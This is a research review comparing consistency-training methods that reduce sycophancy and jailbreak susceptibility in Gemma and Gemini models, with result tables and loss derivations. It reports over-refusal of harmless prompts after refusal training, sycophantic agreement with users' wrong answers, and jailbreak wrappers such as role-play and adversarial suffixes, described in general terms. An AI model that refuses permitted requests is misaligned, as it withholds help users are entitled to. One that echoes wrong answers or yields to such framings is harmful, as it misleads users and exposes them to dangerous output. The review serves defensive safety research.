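Irpan and colleagues trained only the attention blocks and froze the embeddings and MLPs. They did this for every method, including output matching, to save memory. The restriction also suits activation matching, because the cue can affect the shared suffix only through attention. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also freezes the MLPs in its newer methods, which match attention patterns or MLP states.

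The pilot suggested that matching all layers would work better than matching one. To test whether training also had to update all layers, Irpan and colleagues reran activation matching on Gemma 2 2B and updated only the second half of the layers.

| Layers updated | Avoided sycophancy | MMLU accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.0% | 58.6% | 0.612 |
| Second half only | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0.600 |

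The researchers infer that the parts of the network responsible for sycophancy are not all in the later layers. This fits how the residual stream works, because anything the frozen early layers carry from the cue to the question stays in the stream until a later layer removes it.

The evidence is fairly weak, though. Updating every layer made the model clearly more resistant to sycophancy, but its MMLU score was 1.4 points lower, a difference within the margins of error. The confidence intervals for the harmonic means, 0.604 to 0.620 and 0.592 to 0.608, overlap slightly. Updating half the layers also trains half as many parameters, which could lower the score wherever those layers are. A run on the first half alone would have helped to separate the two explanations.

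Training also raised the rate of avoiding sycophancy by only 15 points, from 49% to 64%, whereas patching every layer raised it by 37. The trained model avoided sycophancy about as often as the untrained model patched at layer 20. Training most likely fell short of patching because the trained model's activations on new questions only partly matched the clean ones. Irpan and colleagues also chose among training runs by the harmonic mean of sycophancy avoidance and MMLU accuracy, so they may have passed over a run that avoided sycophancy more often but lost more accuracy.

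### What each method needs in practice

Any ordinary fine-tuning system can run output matching, including the OpenAI service that Chua and colleagues used without access to the model's weights. They could not have used activation matching there, because its training code has to read the residual stream and send gradients back through it. Irpan and colleagues consider output matching easier to use in production for this reason, and they recommend it overall in their blog post.

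Activation matching needs no response tokens as targets. The model processes each clean prompt once instead of writing a full answer, which saves more computation as answers get longer. Shah and colleagues point out that output matching on a reasoning model can involve hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens per example, while the activation loss covers only the tokens before the response.

Selecting the training pairs may still require generating responses. For their jailbreak data, Irpan and colleagues generated responses to both the clean and the wrapped prompt, and kept only pairs where the model refused the clean one and answered the wrapped one. A developer who filters this way already has the clean responses that output matching needs.

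Activation matching also needs much more storage than written answers do. Shah and colleagues compute the clean activations once and save them, so each training step processes only the wrapped prompt. In a model with 30 layers and 2,000 numbers per vector, a 50-token suffix requires 3 million numbers, or 6 megabytes at two bytes each. For 10,000 prompt pairs, that comes to 60 gigabytes, or about 7 gigabytes if the suffixes are six tokens long. The text of 10,000 written answers would fit in a few dozen megabytes.

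In their newer methods, Gautam and colleagues avoid storing activations. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, and switch it off whenever they need a clean reference from the original model. This takes an extra pass through the network for each example.

Saved activations are also tied to one version of the model. Elhage and colleagues explain that the axes of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. If you rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, the model behaves exactly as before. In the two-number example, a quarter turn changes the clean vector from (1.0, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.0). The squared distance between these is 2.5, compared with only 1.0 for the misleading cue, even though the original and rotated models give identical answers.

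A lightly fine-tuned version of the same model may still use similar axes, but training it to match the saved activations would pull it back towards its earlier behaviour. Recomputing the activations takes only one pass over each clean prompt, so a developer has little reason to reuse old ones.

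## Sycophancy in Gemma and Gemini: fresh answers, old answers and activations

Irpan and colleagues compared output matching, activation matching and training on old answers in a sycophancy experiment on five Google models. Four were open models: Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 27 billion. The fifth was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, which they ran with thinking turned off.

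### Five versions of each model

The training questions came from ARC, OpenBookQA and BIG-Bench Hard, the same sources that Chua and colleagues had used. In the wrapped prompts, a user says which option they prefer. The researchers compared five versions of each model:

- The control is the released model without further training.
- The old-answers version learned to give the responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues.
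- The DPO version trained on pairs of its own responses, one better and one worse. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation.
- The activation-matching version trained on its own clean-prompt activations.
- The output-matching version trained on its own clean-prompt responses.

Irpan and colleagues used a weaker control than the earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment did. In that experiment, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a control model on its own answers to clean prompts, which alone reduced sycophancy somewhat. Irpan and colleagues had no such control, so any fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions might have produced some of the gains they report.

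The test used MMLU questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion. The questions were new, but the cue was the same kind as in training, and the test did not cover the other biases in Chua and colleagues' suite.

For each method, the researchers tried several learning rates, which set the size of each training update. They ranked the runs on validation data by the harmonic mean of the share of suggestions avoided, $s$, and MMLU accuracy, $m$:

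$$F=\frac{2sm}{s+m}$$

This score falls if a model gains resistance to sycophancy by losing much of its accuracy, or the reverse. Irpan and colleagues report only the best run for each method, whereas Chua and colleagues averaged eight runs. Irpan and colleagues calculated their 95% confidence intervals by resampling the test questions, so the intervals don't reflect variation between training runs.

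### Preference optimisation on self-generated pairs

Rafailov and others introduced DPO in 2023. It trains a model to favour one response over another, rather than to copy a single target. Irpan and colleagues sampled the preferred response $y^+$ from the model on the clean prompt and the dispreferred response $y^-$ from the same model on the wrapped prompt. Training then used the wrapped prompt $w$ for both. With $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the model in training, the DPO loss is

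$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid w)}{p_0(y^+\mid w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid w)}{p_0(y^-\mid w)}\right)\right]$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model can move from the original. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the dispreferred one.

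Irpan and colleagues call DPO a variant of output matching, and at the start of training the two are very close. Before the first update, both ratios in the formula equal 1, so the expected gradient is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^+\mid w)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^-\mid w)\big]$$

The part for $y^-$ averages to zero, because $y^-$ is the model's own sample on the prompt it trains on. The rest is β/2 times the gradient of output matching. So, on average, both methods begin by moving the model in the same direction.

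They usually end in different places. With unlimited data and independently sampled responses, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$p_\theta(y\mid w)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid w)\left(\frac{p_0(y\mid c)}{p_0(y\mid w)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $c$ is the clean prompt. If β is 1, this is exactly the clean-prompt distribution that output matching aims for. Developers normally choose a smaller value, often around 0.1, which exaggerates every difference between the model's clean and wrapped responses. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the clean prompt and 40% on the wrapped one. At β = 0.5, the lowest loss is already at about 99% accuracy on the wrapped prompt. That would be welcome, but DPO exaggerates accidental differences in wording in the same way.

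The researchers also tried negative preference optimisation, which uses only the bad responses. They dropped it because they could not get it to work well despite much tuning.

### What the old answers did

Each table cell shows the percentage of wrong suggestions the model avoided, followed by its MMLU accuracy.

| Model | Control | Old answers | DPO | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
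| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

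The old answers did by far the most damage to Gemini. Its MMLU accuracy fell by 23.9 points, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before training. In their blog post, Irpan and colleagues call the data "extremely stale" and its effect "catastrophic".

That description does not fit most of the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B lost 8.2 points of accuracy, but it became as resistant to wrong suggestions as it did with output matching. Gemma 3 27B lost 1.7 points and became somewhat more resistant. The old answers had little effect on Gemma 3 4B's accuracy or resistance.

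On Gemma 2 27B, training on the old answers left MMLU accuracy intact but did not reduce sycophancy, whereas output matching and activation matching raised the avoidance rate by 9.6 and 12.0 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers may neither harm nor help a model of this kind. Alternatively, the selection rule may have favoured the run that changed the model least, perhaps because of a low learning rate. The selected run's harmonic mean was 0.736, against 0.735 for the control.

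By the same reasoning, a low enough learning rate would have left Gemini close to its original harmonic mean of 0.881, yet the best run on old answers scored only 0.732. The sweep probably did not include a rate low enough to prevent the damage. The 23.9-point loss therefore comes from a particular training set-up, and a developer who trained more cautiously might have lost less.

Gemini's lower avoidance rate is also ambiguous, because a model can pick the suggested option by mistake. Chua and colleagues' biased reasoning rate corrects for this. Irpan and colleagues describe no such correction, but their figures allow a rough one. MMLU questions have four options, so if the suggested wrong option is random, a model with accuracy $m$ will choose it $(1-m)/3$ of the time even if it ignores the user. For Gemini, this gives:

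| Version of Gemini | Chose the suggested option | Expected without a cue | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.0% | 3.2% | 10.8 |
| Old answers | 18.6% | 11.2% | 7.4 |
| DPO | 27.0% | 3.5% | 23.5 |
| Activation matching | 13.3% | 4.1% | 9.2 |
| Output matching | 10.8% | 3.6% | 7.2 |

On this estimate, training on old answers reduced the cue's influence about as much as output matching did. Gemini agreed with wrong suggestions more often because it made many more mistakes of its own. The estimate would overstate how much training on old answers reduced the cue's influence if some of the lost accuracy came from responses in which the scorer found no valid option, since those responses cannot match the suggestion by chance.

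The correction also helps test whether the models simply learned to contradict users. They could have, because Irpan and colleagues describe the user's preferred option in training as always wrong, not random as in Chua and colleagues' data. A model that had learned to contradict users should choose the suggested option less often than it would without a cue, but all 20 trained models remained at least 7 points above that rate. The training therefore reduced deference without making the models generally contrarian.

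### Was it capability staleness?

Irpan and colleagues conclude that the results support capability staleness, because the old answers never did better than output matching and tied with it only on sycophancy for Gemma 2 2B. There is a strong case that the old answers caused Gemini's drop in accuracy, since the three methods that used Gemini's own responses or activations left its MMLU accuracy between 87.8% and 89.6%. Output matching is the closest comparison, because it also trains on written responses with the same kind of loss function.

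It is much less clear what was wrong with the answers, because the experiment changed several things at once. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less capable than Gemini, wrote in a different style and followed different guidelines.

The most obvious explanation is GPT-3.5 Turbo's low ability. When Chua and colleagues tested it on their training questions, it answered 82.6% of the harder ARC set and 77.0% of OpenBookQA correctly with written reasoning. Weighted by the number of questions from each dataset, its overall accuracy was about 78%, so roughly a fifth of the old answers were probably wrong. The derivation for output matching showed that the loss is lowest when the model copies its source, including the mistakes. Gemini's final MMLU accuracy of 66.4% is also close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 67.9%, which has a margin of error of 5.5 points.

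The other models do not follow this pattern. Gemma 3 27B started more than 13 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo's score and lost only 1.7 points. Gemma 2 2B started below GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 61.0%, and still fell to 52.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's low ability can hardly explain that drop, because it was at least as good as Gemma 2 2B, which was copying its answers. The 8-point loss is too large to dismiss, although the comparison is rough because the two teams used different samples of MMLU and probably different prompts.

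Style could explain both of the large losses. Learning another model's shorter or differently organised reasoning might make a model less accurate, even if that reasoning works well for the model that wrote it. Text from another model also tends to contain more tokens that the model in training assigns low probability. Cross-entropy produces larger gradients for these tokens, so at the same learning rate, another model's text can change a model more than its own text does.

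Changed guidelines are a poor explanation for the lost accuracy, because MMLU tests factual knowledge and reasoning, and few of its questions depend on a developer's policy. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence for or against specification staleness.

A better test would vary one property at a time. Irpan and colleagues suggest taking two models with similar benchmark scores and training each on the other's clean responses, which would show whether another model's text is harmful even when the two models are equally able. A developer could also have Gemini rewrite GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers in its own words while keeping the option each one chose. If accuracy still fell, the wrong answers would be the cause; otherwise, the style would be the more likely cause.

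GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an extreme choice of source, because Chua and colleagues used its June 2023 version, while the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from May 2025. A company is more likely to reuse answers from its own previous model, as Irpan and colleagues did in their jailbreak experiment, where the harm was less consistent. The sycophancy results are good evidence that old answers can badly damage a new model, but they give little guidance on how old the answers can be before this happens.

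### Fresh answers were not enough for DPO

DPO gave the best result of any method on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. It raised the avoidance rate from 48.9% to 72.0%, about 10 points more than output matching, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Its gains on the three larger Gemma models were modest. On Gemini, it reduced avoidance from 86.0% to 73.0%, while MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

The model itself generated both responses in each pair, so stale data cannot have caused the failure on Gemini. Self-generated responses seem to have protected Gemini's general accuracy, but did not guarantee that training would reduce sycophancy.

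One possible cause is that most of Gemini's pairs contained little relevant contrast. Gemma 2 2B followed a wrong suggestion about half the time, so many of its pairs would have combined an independent answer with a sycophantic one. Gemini followed only 14% of the suggestions in the test. If it behaved similarly in training, its two responses usually chose the same option and differed mainly in wording, and DPO would exaggerate those differences. The researchers removed such pairs from their jailbreak data but describe no similar filter for sycophancy. This explanation suggests why DPO might fail to help Gemini, but not why Gemini became much more sycophantic. It also doesn't explain why Gemma 3 4B gained only 4 points even though it originally followed 38% of the suggestions.

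### Output matching and activation matching, model by model

The next table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the two matching methods.

| Model | Avoidance, activation matching | Avoidance, output matching | MMLU, activation matching | MMLU, output matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.9–65.1 | 60.6–62.8 | 57.5–59.7 | 60.5–62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 81.5–83.2 | 79.1–80.9 | 76.7–78.6 | 77.8–79.6 |
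| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3–74.3 | 73.0–75.0 | 65.5–67.5 | 64.9–67.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.2–81.0 | 78.6–80.4 | 82.5–84.1 | 81.5–83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.9–87.4 | 88.5–89.8 | 87.1–88.5 | 88.4–89.8 |

Irpan and colleagues conclude that the methods reduce sycophancy equally well, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result the same way. The average gains across the five models were indeed similar, with activation matching raising the avoidance rate by 10.3 points and output matching by 9.8.

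The results varied by model in ways the averages don't show. On both Gemma 2 models, activation matching increased resistance more than output matching did. The intervals do not overlap, though on the smaller model the gap between them is only a tenth of a point. The smaller model also scored 3 points lower on MMLU with activation matching than with output matching. Its harmonic means were almost identical, at 0.612 and 0.616, so the two runs may just balance resistance and accuracy differently. On both Gemma 3 models, the two methods performed nearly the same.

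On Gemini, the only commercial model in the experiment, output matching was clearly better than activation matching. It raised avoidance from 86.0% to 89.2% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 89.1%, though the two accuracy intervals overlap. Activation matching raised avoidance by only 0.7 points, again with overlapping intervals, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, with intervals that are well apart. Gemini had less sycophancy to remove than the Gemma models, which makes any improvement harder to detect.

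These differences are small enough that another training run might reverse some of them. Gautam and colleagues later tested both methods on five open models and found a much larger advantage for activation matching on sycophancy, so the ranking probably depends on the models and the setup.

Irpan and colleagues had expected activation matching either to be too difficult to train or to work much better than output matching, and neither happened. They also write that activation matching tended to have smaller side effects on MMLU, but the results from their sycophancy experiments don't support this. MMLU accuracy was higher with output matching on three of the five models, and the average change from the control was +0.4 points with output matching and −0.3 with activation matching.

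The training also improved accuracy on some models. Output matching added 1.8 points on Gemma 2 27B, and activation matching added 1.9 on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers find the second result especially interesting because activation matching uses no responses, so the model gets no explicit information about which answers are right. They suggest that the model may have learned to concentrate on relevant facts, or that the training may have prepared it for multiple-choice questions. Training a control model only on clean prompts could help decide between these explanations, because it would expose the model to the format without teaching it to ignore a cue.

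### Does training on one loss reduce the other?

Two methods with similar scores might change the model in the same way. To test this, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on sycophancy data and tracked both losses during each run. They measured the activation distance over the shared prompt tokens while training with output matching, and the cross-entropy of the clean responses while training with activation matching. If the two losses led to similar updates, reducing one should also reduce the other.

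Output matching increased the activation distance, and activation matching barely lowered the cross-entropy. Yet the trained models performed almost identically on the test, avoiding 74.0% and 73.3% of wrong suggestions with MMLU accuracies of 66.0% and 66.5%. A model can therefore become less sycophantic without its activations on the wrapped prompt moving closer to the original clean ones. The patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B had suggested that restoring those activations is one way to reduce sycophancy, and this result indicates that there are others.

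The measurement does not show that output matching leaves the cue's influence on the activations unchanged, because the activation loss adds up differences in every direction, including those that have no effect on the answer. Suppose later layers use only the first entry of a two-number vector to choose an option. The clean vector is (1, 0) and the wrapped vector is (0, 0), so the squared distance is 1. If output matching moves the wrapped vector to (1, 2), the model chooses the same option as on the clean prompt, but the squared distance rises to 4.

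The fixed target also matters because fine-tuning can shift a model's activations on all prompts. Such a shift may increase the distance from the original model's clean activations even if the trained model now processes the clean and wrapped prompts more alike. Measuring the distance between the two prompts' activations in the trained model would distinguish a general shift from a failure to bring the two closer together.

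The nearly flat cross-entropy during activation matching is also compatible with a large change in behaviour. Cross-entropy covers every token of a response, and most tokens affect the wording rather than the choice of answer. Suppose a 100-token response has a total loss of 50 nats, and activation matching raises the probability of the right option from 40% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the loss falls by $\ln(0.9/0.4)\approx 0.81$ nats, or less than 2%. The model would usually give the right answer, but the drop in loss would be hard to see on a plot. Measuring the loss on the answer token separately from the other tokens would show whether activation matching had reproduced the clean choice without the clean wording.

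The two loss curves also don't show where in the network the change occurs. Gautam and colleagues later studied the same 4-billion-parameter model and found that output matching, like activation matching, acts through the residual stream but shifts it in a different direction.

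## Jailbreaks in Gemma and Gemini: answers from the previous model generation

The GPT-3.5 Turbo answers that damaged Gemini in the sycophancy experiment came from another company's model and were about two years out of date. For their jailbreak experiment on the same five models, Irpan and colleagues took the old answers from the previous generation of the same model family. They trained the Gemma 3 models on Gemma 2 responses and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Gemini 2.0 Flash responses. They did not train the two Gemma 2 models on old answers.

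### From a harmful request to a training pair

The clean prompts were harmful instructions from HarmBench, a public collection for testing whether models refuse. The researchers wrapped each one in several ways, such as adding a role-play, putting adversarial text before or after it, or hiding it in a long list of harmless requests. They paired each clean prompt with a wrapped version and kept the pair only if the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the model refused before training.

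Each pair must have a refusal on the clean prompt, which keeps unsafe targets out of the data, and an answer on the wrapped prompt, so that there is a fault to correct.

The filter also raises the refusal rate that the model is trained toward. Suppose a model refuses a request 70% of the time when it is bare and 20% of the time when it is wrapped. Without the filter, consistency training would aim for a 70% refusal rate on the wrapped prompt. With the filter, every sample in which the model complied with the bare request is discarded, so all the remaining targets are refusals and the loss is lowest at a 100% refusal rate. Developers will prefer the higher rate when the request is plainly harmful.

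However, a model could fit such data fairly well by refusing everything. The sycophancy data did not have this problem, because the target answer varied from question to question.

### Safety against helpfulness

Irpan and colleagues measured attack success on two sets of prompts. One came from *ClearHarm*, in which Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) collected 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. They had found that many requests in existing collections are ambiguous, such as requests for medical advice, which some developers allow, and that others become legitimate after a small change of wording. ClearHarm contains only requests whose answers would be useful only for harm, so a refusal is correct under any reasonable policy. With jailbreaks added, Irpan and colleagues had 1,068 prompts from this set, about six per request. Some of the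 jailbreak wrappers had appeared in training and others were new, and the published figures combine the two.

The other set contained 2,040 human-annotated jailbreak attempts from WildguardTest. To measure over-refusal, the researchers used harmless prompts that look harmful, from XSTest, and harmless prompts that imitate the style of a jailbreak, from WildJailbreak.

Each cell in this table gives the attack success rate on ClearHarm, followed by the rate on WildguardTest, in percent. Lower is better.

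| Model | Control | Old answers | DPO | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 39.2 | – | 2.2 / 21.3 | 16.9 / 21.9 | 2.1 / 16.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 44.4 | – | 1.8 / 13.3 | 13.5 / 24.6 | 3.5 / 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 51.4 | 3.9 / 18.7 | 20.8 / 23.6 | 72.4 / 43.2 | 33.7 / 20.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 55.5 | 6.1 / 17.4 | 5.6 / 14.1 | 56.3 / 38.7 | 11.0 / 18.4 |
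| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 47.2 | 11.2 / 13.9 | 3.5 / 8.1 | 52.2 / 24.0 | 2.9 / 8.4 |

The next table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the model answered, on XSTest and then on WildJailbreak. Higher is better.

| Model | Control | Old answers | DPO | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.8 / 95.2 | – | 64.0 / 88.6 | 69.8 / 93.3 | 67.4 / 92.2 |
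| Gemma 2 27B | 74.4 / 93.3 | – | 73.3 / 88.5 | 75.6 / 95.2 | 72.1 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5 / 98.1 | 83.7 / 81.9 | 86.0 / 91.4 | 89.5 / 100.0 | 86.0 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.0 / 97.1 | 83.3 / 69.9 | 86.0 / 76.2 | 94.2 / 100.0 | 93.0 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.5 / 98.1 | 82.6 / 87.5 | 83.7 / 63.8 | 81.4 / 95.2 | 77.9 / 73.1 |

Every method made every model safer. On Gemini, output matching cut the ClearHarm attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, or from about 724 successful attempts to 31. The rate was 11.2% after training on old answers and 52.2% after activation matching. Output matching also made Gemini refuse more harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak, the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, so it wrongly refused about 28 of the 105 prompts instead of 2. It answered 87.5% after training on old answers and 95.2% after activation matching.

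Activation matching was much less effective than output matching on the three newer models, where it lowered the ClearHarm attack success rate by only 18% to 26% in relative terms. On the two Gemma 2 models, it lowered the rate by 69% and 81%. Even on Gemini, activation matching roughly halved attack success on WildguardTest. An average over models or benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how well the method will work on a new model.

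Activation matching also did little harm to helpfulness. Both Gemma 3 models answered every harmless WildJailbreak prompt after it, though that is a gain of only two or three prompts. Irpan and colleagues found this interesting because all the training pairs contained harmful requests, so nothing in the data rewarded the model for answering. They speculate that activation matching taught the models to detect unsafe prompts with high precision but low recall, so they miss many jailbreaks but are usually right when they flag a prompt. This fits the Gemma 3 models well, but the Gemma 2 models caught most of the ClearHarm attacks and still answered about as many harmless prompts as before, so recall was not always low. Gemini lost some helpfulness, answering seven fewer of the 86 XSTest prompts after activation matching.

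DPO had made Gemini more sycophantic, but it cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks on ClearHarm to 3.5%. This fits the suggestion that Gemini's sycophancy pairs had too little contrast, since the jailbreak filter ensured that every jailbreak pair had one refusal and one compliant response. DPO also caused the largest drop on WildJailbreak, to 63.8%.

All of these attacks were set before training. Shah and colleagues later found that activation matching usually held up better than output matching against attackers that adapt to the defended model.

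### Old answers against fresh ones

Training Gemma 3 4B on the old answers protected it much better on ClearHarm than training it on its own answers, with attack success at 3.9% instead of 33.7%. The confidence intervals are far apart. On WildguardTest the two models were almost level, at 18.7% and 20.3%. The model trained on old answers also answered fewer harmless prompts on WildJailbreak, 81.9% against 92.4%, but on XSTest the two differed by only two prompts.

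Gemma 3 27B followed the same pattern. Training on the old answers led to somewhat lower attack success, but the model then answered only 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 89.4% after output matching. On Gemini, the old answers instead left the model less safe but more helpful.

To weigh safety against helpfulness, Irpan and colleagues again selected the best run for each method by a harmonic mean, $F$, this time of the share of HarmBench attacks that fail, $s$, and the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model answers, $h$. OR-Bench is another set of requests that only look harmful. The researchers did not publish $F$ for the test results, but it is easy to calculate from the averages of the two safety benchmarks and the two helpfulness benchmarks.

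| Model | Control | Old answers | DPO | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | – | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | – | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

By this measure, old answers beat fresh ones on two of the three models, though the advantage on Gemini is too small to mean much with so few harmless prompts. Still, Irpan and colleagues point out that Gemini did significantly better with the old answers on WildJailbreak. The two 95% intervals, 80.8% to 93.3% and 64.4% to 81.7%, overlap by about a point, but the gap of about 15 prompts out of 105 is more than sampling alone would usually produce.

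The harmonic mean is also a debatable way to choose a run. Its partial derivatives give the rate at which it trades one goal for the other:

$$\frac{\partial F/\partial s}{\partial F/\partial h}=\left(\frac{h}{s}\right)^2$$

Before training, Gemini averaged 42.5% for safety and 93.8% for helpfulness on the test benchmarks. At those levels, one more point of safety raises the score as much as 4.9 more points of helpfulness, so a model can score higher despite many more wrong refusals if it also becomes safer. A company whose users mostly ask harmless questions might prefer to weigh the two differently. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of Gemini's lost helpfulness to the selection rule, and say that some other settings for output matching gave smaller safety gains with fewer wrong refusals.

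This also weakens the comparison between old and fresh answers. Each method can produce a range of results, from mild to aggressive, and the tables show one point from each range. A milder run of output matching on Gemini might have done as well as the old answers on both attack success rate and helpfulness. Comparing old and fresh answers at the same attack success rate would better show which leaves the model more helpful.

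Specification staleness, in which the Gemma 3 models pick up an older, stricter refusal policy from Gemma 2, may partly explain the XSTest results but does not explain those on WildJailbreak. On XSTest, the untrained Gemma 2 models answered only 69.8% and 74.4% of the harmless prompts, while the untrained Gemma 3 models answered 89.5% and 93.0%. Training on Gemma 2's answers lowered the Gemma 3 rates to 83.7% and 83.3%. On WildJailbreak, Gemma 2 answered at least 93% of the prompts, but Gemma 3 27B answered only 69.9% after training on Gemma 2's answers, far less than either Gemma 2 or the untrained 27B model.

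Text from another model tends to produce larger gradients, which could explain this better. At the same learning rate, the old refusals may have pushed the Gemma 3 models further towards refusing in general. That would explain why attacks on them succeeded less often and why they became less helpful, but Gemini would then have to be an exception or have been trained less aggressively.

### General knowledge after refusal training

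Over-refusal is a poor measure of whether a model has become less capable, so Irpan and colleagues also tested the jailbreak-trained models on MMLU. The table gives accuracy with 95% confidence intervals, next to the untrained models' scores from the sycophancy experiment.

| Model | Untrained | Old answers | Output matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.9 | 64.3 (63.3–65.4) | 65.9 (64.8–66.9) |
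| Gemma 3 27B | 81.4 | 81.1 (80.2–81.9) | 82.7 (81.9–83.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3 | 84.9 (84.1–85.8) | 85.4 (84.6–86.2) |

Fresh answers scored higher on all three models, by 1.6 points on both Gemma 3 models and half a point on Gemini. The intervals overlap on Gemma 3 4B and Gemini and just touch on Gemma 3 27B, but this doesn't rule out a real difference. Judging by the interval widths, the standard error of the gap is about 0.8 points on Gemma 3 4B and 0.6 on Gemma 3 27B, so the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain either gap. However, the intervals don't cover differences between training runs, which could easily be as large as the gaps.

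Gemini lost about five points on MMLU with either source of answers, assuming that the two experiments ran the test in the same way. Fresh targets did not prevent this loss. Gemini may have begun refusing some test questions, since MMLU covers subjects such as virology and computer security. Training on a thousand refusals may also have made it worse at answering multiple-choice questions.

Han and colleagues saw a far worse loss when they built jailbreak pairs the same way for three open models. Output matching on 100 harmful requests cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 32–38% to 0–4%, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b dropped to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. Old data cannot have been the cause, because the targets were the model's own refusals. The nine epochs of training on the pairs may have been too many, and the refusals may also have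 taught the model to stop reasoning. In the sycophancy data for the same model, some targets lacked a reasoning section, and the model collapsed until Han and colleagues removed those targets.

### The missing harmless examples

Developers normally add examples of harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation, and expect that adding them would reduce over-refusal. They are probably right, because without such examples, training doesn't penalize a model for refusing too much. Shah and colleagues report that their extra loss on harmless prompts restores lost usefulness, especially with output matching.

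Training only on refusals can make a model refuse many safe requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. In one version, they used only refusals that the model itself had generated when instructed to refuse. The average rate of unsafe responses on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

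López-Ávila and colleagues then tested where the answers to harmless prompts should come from. The trained model refused 15.2% of the safe XSTest prompts when an outside model had written those answers, and 5.2% when Qwen had written its own and a classifier had checked them. In another version, which filled gaps in the refusal data differently, the rate fell from 25.2% to 4.4%. The models trained on Qwen's own answers gave slightly more unsafe responses, and the researchers caution that the datasets were not perfectly matched. Still, the result suggests that the source of the answers may matter most for the harmless examples, which Irpan and colleagues left out. A developer who reuses old refusals might still gain by generating new harmless answers.

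The over-refusal results also depend on the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored responses from versions of itself as well as from the Gemma models. Irpan and colleagues labelled difficult cases by hand and measured the judge's agreement with those labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 for refusals and 0.82 for harmful compliance. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary responses, but with only 86 or 105 prompts in a set, a few misjudged responses could noticeably change the results.

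### Two styles of refusal and one combined run

Irpan and colleagues read Gemini's responses and found that when it turned down a harmful request, it either refused directly or played along with the scenario without giving the dangerous information. It did both after output matching and after activation matching, but after activation matching it played along this way more often and explained its refusals more. In one example, the prompt asked Gemini to play a boastful expert who never declines a question. After output matching, Gemini dropped the role and refused in standard language, whereas after activation matching it kept the boastful voice but used it to warn about the legal and physical dangers.

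The researchers suggest that output matching makes responses less varied because it trains the model on specific words, while activation matching constrains the wording less. They base this on reading transcripts and give no counts. An evasive answer is harder to judge than a flat refusal, because a model that stays in character while discussing a dangerous subject may reveal some useful detail.

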